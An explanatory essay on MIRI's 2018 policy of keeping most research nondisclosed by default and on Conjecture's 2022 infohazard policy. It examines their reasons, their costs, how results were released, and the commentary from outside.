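# Nondisclosed-by-default research at MIRI and Conjecture

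## What are these policies, and who adopted them?

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new research results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". In July 2022 Conjecture, a startup in London, published its internal policy for sorting its projects into secret, private and public. Both organizations were trying to make advanced AI safe, and both thought that some of what they found might make AI more dangerous if other people learned of it.

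### The worry behind the policies

Both organizations worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. MIRI (2019) described its goal as understanding how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals. In MIRI's 2018 announcement, Nate Soares, then its executive director, gave an example of why this might be hard. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. Soares feared that training an AI system very hard towards one goal could likewise produce a system that pursues a different one.

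Researchers in the field distinguish alignment from capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Capabilities research makes systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Both organizations worried about this research leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Estimates of when AGI will arrive are called timelines, and people with "short timelines" expect it soon.

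In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that they now thought shorter AGI timelines more likely than before, partly because DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had beaten the best human players without any large conceptual advance. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. Conjecture started five years later and assumed short timelines from the outset.

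Publishing alignment research can look risky because it may speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose a researcher studies how a neural network learns, hoping to control it better, and notices a way to train it faster. Once the trick is public, any AI company can use it, including companies that do little alignment work. AGI then arrives a little sooner, and alignment researchers have less time to finish their work. MIRI gave this as a reason for holding back some of its work in 2017. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) went further and took it as certain that some employees would work on projects of this kind, because alignment research can produce ideas for making AI more capable.

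Such a finding is usually called an "infohazard", short for information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition leaves out false information, whose harms Bostrom thought obvious. It is otherwise very broad, covering both thermonuclear weapon blueprints and film spoilers.

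Bostrom also distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to do harm because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Idea hazards fit AI research better, since much of what a laboratory might want to protect is a method or a hunch. But Bostrom was compiling a catalogue and explicitly did not weigh the harms against the benefits of open information, so an organization cannot use his definition to decide what to withhold. In AI safety, people tend to apply "infohazard" to the information itself, and Conjecture narrowed the word further to information that would speed up AGI.

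### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. For some years it mainly built communities of people who took the risks of AI seriously. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, mathematical research on how a reasoning system should form beliefs and make decisions, especially when the system is part of the world it reasons about. One well-known result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI published most of this work.

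In 2017 MIRI added a second line of research, which became the main work it kept internal. Soares described its first theme as a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure behind modern machine learning, which improves a neural network's outputs by repeatedly making small adjustments to the numbers inside it. MIRI hoped to find a method that was as broadly applicable but easier to understand and align. The researchers built software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares warned that most outsiders would find the work of academic interest only, and that its algorithms would not soon be sorting cat pictures.

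Both lines of work served what MIRI calls deconfusion, which Soares defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". An example in the announcement is infinity, which a student today can discuss coherently but the best mathematicians of 1700 could not.

When MIRI announced the policy, Soares ran the organization and Yudkowsky was a senior research fellow and board member. In October 2023, MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. MIRI acknowledged in the announcement that Yudkowsky's views already strongly influenced its strategy.

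Donors paid for all of this, and MIRI grew fastest in the years when it told the public least about its research. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), it raised just over $5.1 million from 637 contributors in 2018 and spent just over $3.75 million. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when the pandemic added the cost of moving staff out of the city. The research team doubled over 2018 and 2019 and was due to reach 20 people in February 2020.

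### The norm of open publication, and the 2018 announcement

In 2018, AI researchers shared their work very freely. They usually posted papers on arXiv, a free online archive without peer review, before a journal or conference had judged them. Anyone, including competitors, could read about a new method as soon as it was written up. It was not unusual for companies to withhold results to protect a product, but MIRI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and Soares acknowledged that people would naturally expect it to do good by publishing.

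MIRI had already begun to depart from this norm in 2017, when it said that its new exploratory research would stay non-public until at least late that year, after which it would reassess. An announcement on 22 November 2018, published under Soares's name with parts written by several staff members, extended the practice to most of MIRI's research. Under this policy, most results stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decides to release them, usually because it expects a specific safety benefit from doing so.

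Fear of helping capabilities research was one of several reasons for the policy. Soares also thought secrecy would make the research go faster, and that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders.

Six days later the news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called MIRI the first prominent group to "stop openly publishing all of its findings". It described the decision as a break with computer science's tradition of openness and the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how to handle potentially dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because "it generates data for the community about what the consequences are". OpenAI, still a nonprofit research group at the time, had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own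 publishing in future. Clark said OpenAI was at an early stage of acting on this.

Axios's phrase about "all" findings is ambiguous, but it is accurate only if it means that MIRI would no longer publish everything, not that it would publish nothing. MIRI's own word was "most". That same autumn it released *Embedded Agency*, a long exposition of its agent-foundations research, and a steady run of mathematical posts followed over the next two years. "Radio silent" fairly describes the 2017 research programme, whose technical details MIRI said it would not distribute any time soon.

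The rule covered MIRI's other research as well as that programme. MIRI (2018), a fundraising post published four days after the announcement, could give the impression that it covered only the new directions, because the post mentioned them together with the policy. But the later *2018 in Review* describes the policy as applying to MIRI's research overall, and adds that the non-public share that year was larger than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations work, had expected. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Bourgon wrote that most of the work in MIRI's other programmes was also nondisclosed-by-default, and that what the public saw was unrepresentative of the whole.

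### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, founded it with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates the organization's formation to March 2022, with the three founders and five early employees. Most of them came from EleutherAI, an online research collective that built and released open-source language models.

Conjecture was also a for-profit company. Its launch post, Conjecture (2022), listed Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among the company's investors, and explained that selling products would let it raise money quickly while the founders kept complete control.

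Conjecture's researchers studied large language models of the kind that AI companies were building. Some worked on interpretability, which means finding out what the parts of a neural network compute. Others developed a theory that GPT-like models simulate many different text-producing characters, instead of the usual view of a model as an agent with goals. A third group wrote about the history and philosophy of alignment research, and for a time Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator for independent researchers. Conjecture intended to train and study state-of-the-art models without advancing the frontier of capabilities.

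This choice of subject made the worry about capabilities much more immediate than it was at MIRI. Conjecture code that trained networks faster would be useful to another laboratory at once. If MIRI's search for a new kind of optimization ever helped capabilities researchers, it would probably do so years later and in a way nobody could foresee.

Conjecture published its policy on 29 July 2022, after taking comments from researchers elsewhere, including Yudkowsky, and made it binding on every employee. Each project is secret, private or public. Staff may share a secret project with named individuals, a private one with a loosely defined group, and a public one with anyone. The policy applies only to information that could speed up AGI, and a new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out as secret.

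### How much each policy covered

MIRI presumed that a result found there would stay internal until MIRI decided otherwise, whatever its subject. A harmless theorem in decision theory needed a decision before release just as a promising new algorithm did, although "most" allowed exceptions that Soares did not specify.

Conjecture's policy depended on what the information was about. It expressly exempted anything merely embarrassing or bad for the company's reputation, and it would not ordinarily cover an essay on the history of alignment research. Conjecture could therefore resolve in November 2022 to publish faster, including rough and even "stupid" work, while still withholding whatever its policy covered. A nondisclosed-by-default organization could hardly have made the same promise without changing its policy.

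The contrast is a little less sharp than this. In its April 2022 launch post, Conjecture had described its publication model as "non-disclosure-by-default", with an internal review of everything it shared, which is closer to MIRI's rule than the July policy is. The July policy's category of work that "could conceivably lead to progress in capabilities" is also broad for a company that studied large language models, so how much of Conjecture's work ended up secret would depend on how its staff interpreted "conceivably".

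### Timeline

MIRI's rule outlasted the 2017 research programme that had prompted much of it. MIRI stopped focusing on that programme at the end of 2020, when Soares judged that it had largely failed. In 2023, MIRI began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change MIRI's new top priority, though some technical research continued.

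| Date | Organization | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | MIRI | Begins a new research programme and keeps the exploratory work non-public |
| 22 November 2018 | MIRI | Announces that most of its research is nondisclosed-by-default |
| 21 December 2020 | MIRI | Publishes a strategy update and starts looking for other research plans |
| March 2022 | Conjecture | Forms in London |
| 29 July 2022 | Conjecture | Publishes its internal infohazard policy |
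| 23 November 2022 | Conjecture | Publishes a retrospective on its first eight months |
| 2023 | MIRI | Turns to policy and communications as its main work |

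## Why did MIRI stop publishing most of its research by default?

Soares gave his reasons in MIRI's 2018 announcement, cautioning that he was only describing his own thinking and that the reasons need not persuade every rational person to do the same. He feared helping capabilities research, but his other reasons mostly concerned speed. He was in a hurry, and thought MIRI would reach the important ideas sooner if its researchers did not have to explain them to outsiders or worry about publishing them.

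### Deconfusion

Both lines of argument depend on the kind of research MIRI was doing, which aimed at deconfusion. Soares's main example of deconfusion comes from physics. In the nineteenth century Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects. He had a good intuition for how they worked, but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, found a mathematical language for it and reduced it to a few equations, which let other people learn the theory accurately and build on it quickly.

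Soares thought that alignment was still at Faraday's stage. One example is the idea that an AI system becomes more dangerous once it reasons about the real world. Few people fear that AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, because it reasons only about a Go board. A dangerous system would presumably contain some model of reality, but Soares could not say what counts as one. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is evidently thinking about the real world, even though many of their beliefs are false, whereas a chessboard is not a model of reality. Soares suspected that even his questions about this were confused.

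He expected alignment to look significantly easier once someone could state the problem precisely. He also feared that AGI could arrive before then, because evolution, a process that involves no understanding, produced human intelligence.

Soares thought history showed that small groups tend to do this clarifying work, and that the results spread fast once they make sense. In 1998, he wrote, even serious thinkers about AI risk said things that now sound muddled, such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares concluded that MIRI could leave persuasion for later, or to others. The example doesn't really favour secrecy, though, since much of the debate before Bostrom's book was public.

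### What the 2017 programme was looking for

MIRI (2017), a fundraising post from the first year of the programme, set out its strategy. MIRI thought that the developers of AGI would need to know what problem each part of their system was working on, and how the parts worked together. It did not expect that they could gain this understanding of most kinds of AGI later, at least not without years of delay. So it wanted them to start with designs that were easy to understand.

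Gradient descent does not give developers that understanding, because nobody chooses how the trained network arrives at its outputs, and nobody can easily read it off. MIRI was looking for an alternative that would let people inspect and aim what it produced, even if it was no faster, cheaper or more convenient than existing machine learning. MIRI also wanted to build components of thinking whose reasoning people could follow, without going back to the hand-written logical rules of early AI. It hoped to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had studied that way before.

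The programme grew out of ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had started on a predecessor about three years earlier. It was also attractive because good programmers from many backgrounds could help with it, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. The programmers also got quick feedback from whether their code passed its checks. Soares acknowledged that the evidence of progress was thin. For the time being, people had to judge it mostly by abstract argument, with few working demonstrations.

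Outsiders had even less to go on, because MIRI kept the technical details to itself. Several responded in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that linked to the announcement. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that any choice of method could keep a program that recognizes cats from being very complicated. Steiner suggested that one could perhaps build it from reusable pieces about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. Outsiders could not tell whether MIRI was trying something like this or had a better answer.

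### Why an alignment insight might be dangerous

Soares used two analogies to explain the risk. One was interval arithmetic. Computers usually round numbers as they calculate, and the errors can build up unnoticed. To show how large the error could be, interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a program knows only that a quantity lies between 4 and 9, it reports that the square root lies between 2 and 3. This takes more work than an ordinary calculation, so the inventor of interval arithmetic could publish it without making any computer faster. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain.

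Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms, even though it isn't enough by itself to build an image classifier and an engineer can build one without thinking about it much. A successful theory of how to build alignable AI might likewise start new lines of capabilities research, in which case Soares thought it much less clear that publishing would do good.

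A researcher cannot tell at the time which sort of insight they have found. Deconfusion produces basic concepts, and what follows from a basic concept depends on what other people later combine it with. The mathematicians who first worked out the odds in games of chance could not have foreseen neural networks. Soares thought it was very hard to know which ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later, and concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its work, with "potentially very long delays".

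Well before 2018, MIRI was nervous about releasing research that might be dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the announcement that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the result contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's early theory of rational choice.

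The analogies show that both outcomes are possible but not how often each happens, and Soares offered no estimate. The history of probability theory also does not show that one group could have held back machine learning by keeping quiet, because other mathematicians would probably have found the same theorems. Withholding an idea slows capabilities research only while nobody else has it. Soares listed independent discovery among the drawbacks of delay, but he counted it as wasted effort and did not discuss how it weakens the protection secrecy provides.

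Soares also accepted that the risk shrinks if AGI is near. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks by gradient descent, was already about to produce AGI, a new theory would not have time to change how people built it. Most of the value of MIRI's work would then come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. But people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and Soares was not comfortable with a plan that was safe only if it arrived soon.

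This is in tension with the argument from haste. MIRI had most reason to hurry if AGI was close, and most reason to fear helping capabilities research if it was far off. Someone who is unsure of the date can reasonably worry about both, but the tradeoff changes with the date. If AGI is a few years away, a withheld finding has little time to reach the people building it, and there is little danger from publishing to justify the wait. Secrecy for the sake of safety therefore made most sense if MIRI was going to succeed and had decades to do so.

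A LessWrong commenter called rk asked whether researchers could treat different kinds of work differently. Perhaps AGI needs deep new insights, as people at MIRI tended to think, and researchers should share those cautiously. Or perhaps existing methods will be enough, a possibility associated with Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Work that could help only with existing kinds of systems might then be safe to publish. Soares's argument seems to allow this, since he thought the danger lay in basic concepts, but his policy was not limited to work on those concepts.

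### Would secrecy help researchers think?

Soares also thought that expecting to publish could limit researchers' own thinking. He wrote that many MIRI researchers "flinch away from having insights" when they haven't worked out how those insights could affect capabilities. That takes a lot of effort, so they usually haven't done it. A researcher who expects to publish learns, half-consciously, to avoid whole areas where an idea might turn out to be dangerous. Soares thought these areas were wide and might include most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for.

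Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues and put off judging whether it was dangerous until someone wanted to release it. Soares thought this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly, because nobody had to resolve it before speaking. MIRI had tried a smaller version of the policy the year before. In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI said one purpose of keeping the exploratory work private was to spare researchers from weighing the safety of each new result.

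The evidence came from "closed" retreats and research rooms, where everyone knew that nobody would pass the ideas on, except perhaps after a long and irritating bureaucratic process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further.

This is weak evidence. The reports came from MIRI's own researchers, including Soares, who knew what the closed setting was meant to achieve. Soares gave no numbers and described no comparison with an open retreat on the same subject. MIRI ran "a large number of internal research retreats" in 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018), so it could probably have made at least an informal comparison.

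Retreats may also be productive for reasons unconnected with secrecy. Bourgon wrote in MIRI's 2020 update that small research retreats seem to lead to unusually productive conversations, presumably in large part because they are new and short. Bourgon suspected other causes as well, and pointed to researchers who had spent the pandemic living and working together in quieter, more rural places. Many of them found that research felt faster, and since their work had mostly been secret before they moved, secrecy cannot explain the improvement.

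*Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013), a controlled experiment on a related question, gives Soares some support. It divided 733 people into matched groups for a software contest in computational biology. In some groups participants disclosed their solutions during the contest, and in others only at the end. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects experiments on innovation policy, early disclosure steered people efficiently towards improving existing solutions but limited how widely they searched. Disclosure at the end could therefore work better when nobody has a workable solution yet, as was the case in alignment in 2018. However, according to the lab's page *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, on the same experiment, late disclosure brought more effort and more independent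 experimentation, but much of the effort went into poor approaches.

People in the contest searched less widely when they could see other people's solutions, but Soares was worried about researchers who expected others to see their work, which the experiment doesn't test. MIRI's staff could still read everyone else's papers and talk to each other, so if the contest is any guide, MIRI's secrecy pushed outsiders to search more widely. The contestants also all disclosed their work in the end, which MIRI had not promised to do.

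Some commenters recognized the feeling Soares described. Davidmanheim wrote that people in biosecurity face a similar problem, because talking publicly about how to prevent an attack could give bad actors ideas. He added that having to keep one's thinking separate from one's conversation "imposes a real cost". MIRI's policy did not remove that separation, because researchers could speak more freely inside the office but had to be more careful outside it. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer who worked with MIRI, wrote that some projects did not "seem to work behind closed doors" because they needed much more outside feedback.

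Soares also argued that nondisclosure helps researchers focus, though he did not consider this a major consideration on its own. He wrote that scientists working on something new have often been solitary or isolated, and that many startup founders say staying in "stealth mode" helps them concentrate. Away from an audience, a researcher can develop a new way of describing a problem without having to keep translating it into the language others use. Ben Pace, another commenter, found this convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the value of three years spent working alone in the 1940s. Such examples are skewed toward success, because people tend to remember the isolated workers who succeeded and not those who spent years alone on a bad idea.

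### Useless to outsiders, but risky to publish?

Soares also argued that outsiders would lose little. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. He thought MIRI's half-confused notes would help outsiders even less than its finished papers had, and that writing them up would take time away from research.

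It is odd to call ideas both useless to outsiders and too dangerous to publish, because notes that nobody can use can't help anyone build AGI sooner. Both claims can be true if they refer to different times, since an idea may be useless to everyone now but useful in ten years, when MIRI can no longer take it back. They can also both be true if they refer to different readers. Soares said that few outsiders shared MIRI's confusions, so few would benefit from seeing it clear them up, whereas a great many people would want a better way to train AI.

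But the claims weaken each other somewhat. Problems such as missing definitions or unexplained motives make a rough idea hard to use for alignment and capabilities researchers alike. As MIRI's account gets clearer, publishing it becomes both more useful and more dangerous. On this reasoning, the finished theory would be more dangerous to release than the early notes, yet Soares planned to hold back the notes and hoped eventually to share the theory.

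He used Faraday as an example again, arguing that Faraday had no need to promote his journal because most scientists could skip it and wait for Maxwell's equations. That is fair for most scientists, but Maxwell had to read Faraday first. *Maxwell on Faraday* (2009), a post on the physics blog Skulls in the Stars, quotes Maxwell as saying he had resolved to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read through Faraday's *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Maxwell, James Clerk*, Faraday's *Researches* dates from 1839, Maxwell began publishing on the subject in the 1850s, and his equations appeared in his 1873 *Treatise*. Other physicists later gave them their modern form.

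Maxwell, who tidied up Faraday's ideas, was a stranger with different skills working from Faraday's published work. If Faraday had shared his results only with his own staff, he would have needed to hire Maxwell to get this help. Soares invited outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch or apply for a job, but outsiders have to know roughly what an organization is working on to see that they could help.

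Donald Hobson made a similar point about newcomers. Hobson thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work now to find out whether they were any good at it. Hobson accepted that some discussions should stay private, but suggested that MIRI put its notes online once it understood a subject well enough to be confident that they were safe. MIRI would not need to write formal papers, because dedicated readers would read "rough scraps".

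A year earlier, MIRI had valued writing more highly. A footnote to its 2017 strategy update said that the benefits of the writing process and the resulting papers would often outweigh the time and attention that writing up results takes. Even in 2018, Soares wrote that the researchers behind the logical induction paper became less confused by writing it. Researchers can keep some of this benefit under a secrecy rule by writing for each other, but then they save less time.

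### The plan depended on a later release

Soares did not intend the secrecy to be permanent. He wrote that if MIRI's research was going to be useful, its findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI. He wanted to keep open the choice of which findings to develop further and whom to tell, since MIRI could choose better later, when it knew more about where each idea led. It might tell the general public, other safety groups that kept their research closed, or groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good.

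The plan required MIRI to succeed in its research, explain the results clearly enough for others to use, decide that releasing them was safe, and find a suitable recipient, all before anyone built AGI. In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI had discussed sharing new insights with leading developers, most of whom it was on good terms with. But in the same post MIRI also listed standards for a project that could be trusted to build AGI, including strong security, closed research and a heavy emphasis on alignment, and said that no existing project met them all. By 2018 Soares was willing to share work before it was fully distilled if a project with the right values and security approached MIRI, but he named no candidate.

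Soares also set no date for revisiting the question, although in 2017 MIRI had promised to reassess its private projects that autumn. Without a deadline, the default could keep results private for years without anyone deciding to withhold them. He recognized that the later a result came out, the less time others would have to build on it. He did not discuss publishing failed approaches, which can save other researchers time by showing them what not to try. This omission mattered more than he expected, because the main programme largely failed.

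TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals and impact, wrote that the policy was understandable and possibly beneficial, but that it would be frustrating to unknowingly duplicate MIRI's insights about a new kind of optimization. John_Maxwell saw an advantage in duplication, saying that NASA would give the same specification to three independent teams and let the resulting programs vote, because all three were unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Several alignment teams working separately might likewise avoid sharing one fatal mistake. But NASA combined the three programs at the end, and alignment teams could do the same only if MIRI eventually shared its work.

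### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with them.
- It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up other people's research by sharing insights as they came.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
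- It would find it harder to raise money, since donors could not easily judge work they could not see.
- It would have to bear the social costs and the extra administration that come with keeping secrets.

He expected these costs to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. He was not very worried about failing to speed up others' work, because he thought early deconfusion work was of little use to them. He said MIRI would work hard to offset some of the damage to recruiting, but that the remaining costs "will probably be paid in full". He still expected the policy to produce a significant net gain in speed.

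MIRI could recruit people by meeting them instead of doing joint research with them. It invited programmers to four-and-a-half-day workshops run with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training nonprofit of which Salamon was president, and in the summer of 2018 it had taken six interns and 30 summer fellows. It was also looking for less unusual people than before. Candidates needed the ability of a very good Google programmer, but no doctorate, background in machine learning or research experience. As a rough test, Soares suggested that anyone who was not excited by logical induction, which MIRI had already published, would probably not be excited by the new work either.

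Soares thought MIRI could do without much outreach. Most safety-motivated research already seemed to him aimed at influence and building the field, so MIRI's time was better spent on the problem itself. He contrasted this with the situation before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers met to discuss safety. Pace thought being closed by default was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and building the field, but a sensible one for an organization that intended only to do research for the next few years.

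MIRI's finances had also improved, and Soares now considered funding less of a constraint, though still one. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2017 had brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target of $1.25 million, and it also had a three-year grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder. It was secure enough to tell long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to consider giving to other projects. These donors had mostly come to know MIRI while it was publishing most of its research, so their generosity was little evidence of how long people would keep funding research they could not see.

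## Who could still learn of MIRI's results, and who decided?

Soares put off most questions about release, and MIRI never published rules that answered them. Readers have to piece together how the default worked from the 2018 announcement, a forum comment Soares wrote a year later, and remarks by people who worked at MIRI or received its funding.

### The release test

Soares wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI released a result only after an explicit decision to do so, usually based on a specific safety benefit it expected. It was therefore not enough for a result to be harmless. Soares did not say what other reasons might justify release.

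He also did not say who would decide. It could have been the researcher who found the result, the whole team, or Soares himself as executive director. He described no way to challenge a refusal. The closest he came to a procedure was saying that ideas from closed retreats and research rooms could get out only with everyone's active support, but that applied to those settings, not to MIRI's research as a whole.

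Even before the policy, MIRI took almost six months to decide whether to disclose logical induction, according to one online commenter.

Some results stayed unpublished because nobody wrote them up. The tiling agents problem, one of MIRI's older puzzles, asks how a reasoning system can justifiably trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. Soares reported in the announcement that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version while working mainly on new lines of research. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into papers. MIRI (2018) told donors that its recent public results in agent foundations were relatively small beside two forthcoming papers, this one and another that came out in 2019. MIRI still called the tiling paper forthcoming in May 2019, and it does not appear among the highlights MIRI listed for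 2020. Despite Soares's explanation, an outsider had no way to tell a paper he hadn't finished from one MIRI had decided to hold back.

### Sharing with selected outsiders

MIRI could release results to selected groups instead of publishing them to the general public. Soares had in mind other closed safety research groups and groups with a strong commitment to "security mindset and the common good". Security mindset is the habit of looking for ways a system could fail before trusting it.

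In 2018 there were few groups of either kind. If Axios was right that MIRI was the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings, MIRI had hardly any closed groups to share with. Soares named three other dedicated safety teams, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and recommended all three as places to work. He did not say whether he would trust any of them with unpublished results.

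In November 2019, Rob Bensinger of MIRI made it a little clearer what MIRI meant by a trustworthy group. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum had asked when MIRI would explain the standards it set in 2017 for a project that could safely build AGI. Bensinger replied that some of these topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had gone back and forth about how to discuss them, but he did explain one standard, "trustworthy command". Everyone in the chain of command would have to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and non-technical leaders could not object if technical leaders needed to delete the code or abort the project. MIRI might have asked less of a group that only wanted to read a theorem. But security mindset and commitment to the common good were among both the 2017 standards and MIRI's criteria for a trustworthy group, and in 2017 MIRI had said that no existing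 project met all of the standards.

Neither the announcement nor MIRI's 2018 and 2020 reviews mention MIRI giving a withheld result to an outside group. This is weak evidence that it never did, because a group that shares secrets privately has little reason to announce it. The one relevant anecdote suggests that safety groups kept secrets from each other. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2019 that he had recently talked to a safety researcher at another organization, and that each of them knew things from work that they could not tell the other. He thought several safety groups held beliefs based on arguments they were reluctant to share with each other, and that this was one reason the groups had diverged.

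Joining MIRI was the surest way to learn more, but Soares wrote that staff had to be in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting.

### Researchers who kept publishing

Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in late 2019, after an internship with Christiano and others at OpenAI. He announced that his research would remain public by default, and that MIRI had agreed his agenda was "a reasonable exception". He worked on inner alignment, which means making sure a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded. He particularly wanted to solve this for amplification, Christiano's proposal for training strong AI systems with help from weaker ones.

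Hubinger would review his results for possible harm, then try to publish whatever he did not believe posed a meaningful risk. This reversed MIRI's general rule, under which results stayed private unless somebody had a reason to release them. He also expected to keep working with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, which would have been awkward if he could not tell them what he had found.

A comment under Hubinger's announcement describes more of MIRI's practice than the 2018 post does. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) attributes the comment to Soares, who wrote that if all the researchers on a programme think it should obviously be public, then it should be, and that this "doesn't require a bunch of bureaucracy". He expected the policy to help when researchers felt partly uneasy about publishing, and said it was there to enable them, not to put them through needless procedures.

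This is much looser than the 2018 test. Researchers who all agreed did not need to name a safety benefit, and the decision was apparently theirs. Soares presented this as his own view of the policy, but he was running MIRI, so his view presumably counted for a lot. He did not say what happened when researchers disagreed. If everyone had to find a release obvious for it to go ahead without fuss, one doubter could at least force a longer discussion. That would rarely affect someone like Hubinger, who had his own research agenda, but it would matter much more for the 2017 programme, which employed a growing team.

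Soares cautioned that social incentives in machine learning favoured publishing, and he expected many researchers to conclude too quickly that their work was obviously safe. He wanted deciding against publication to be socially pleasant as well as officially allowed. He said the policy was meant to remove pressure to decide too early, "not to override researchers' considered conclusions". An outsider could reasonably worry about the opposite pressure, because a researcher at an organization whose leaders admire caution may find it easier to feel uneasy about a result than to insist that it is obviously harmless.

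Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI funded as a research associate, wrote that the nondisclosure policy had no direct effect on her, and that she had used her own judgement both before and after MIRI adopted it. She made the vast majority of her work public, as far as the effort of writing it up allowed, and what she kept back was mostly early ideas she never developed. When she thought a line of inquiry would increase risk, she did not pursue it.

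Soares had wanted to spare researchers this kind of early decision, but he was mostly worried about those who flinched without noticing. Kosoy made hers deliberately. She also thought the field needed more public discussion of how to decide whether publishing something does good or harm. MIRI's policy kept results private by default but gave little guidance on how to decide whether to publish them.

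### What staff could say in public

Another commenter on Hubinger's announcement warned against accepting secrets lightly. The commenter argued that people who know even one important secret find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, for fear of letting something slip, and can't tell others the true reasons for their beliefs. The commenter gave MIRI staff and US officials with security clearances as examples.

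Shlegeris answered questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 November 2019. He divided his time about equally between technical work, most of it nondisclosed-by-default, and recruitment and outreach. He spoke only for himself and generally would not run his answers past anyone else at MIRI. He described his technical work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related software, and warned that he couldn't answer many questions about it because it wasn't public. But when someone asked whether he would mark the questions he skipped for secrecy, he replied that he did not expect to skip any.

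Both statements can be true because hardly anyone asked for technical details. People asked about strategy, careers and his opinions, and he answered frankly. He said that many of his beliefs differed substantially from those of his coworkers, and that he often wondered whether MIRI's research directions were good and whether he should spend more time evaluating them. He also admitted that he had been wrong a year earlier to expect MIRI to hire about ten engineers, since it had hired around five. The questioner had found only two because MIRI had not yet announced some of the others.

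Shlegeris was much less specific about why MIRI's own approach might work. Asked for the general motivation behind it, he said that ordinary machine learning would produce systems nobody could interpret, that neither better transparency tools nor special training would fix this, and that the only hope was to have "a much clearer picture of what we're doing" when building such systems. The questioner pointed out that this was a case against current methods, and that he hadn't described MIRI's approach or explained why it could succeed. The objection is fair, but MIRI's policy made it hard for Shlegeris to answer, because a detailed defence of the approach would have required disclosing its details.

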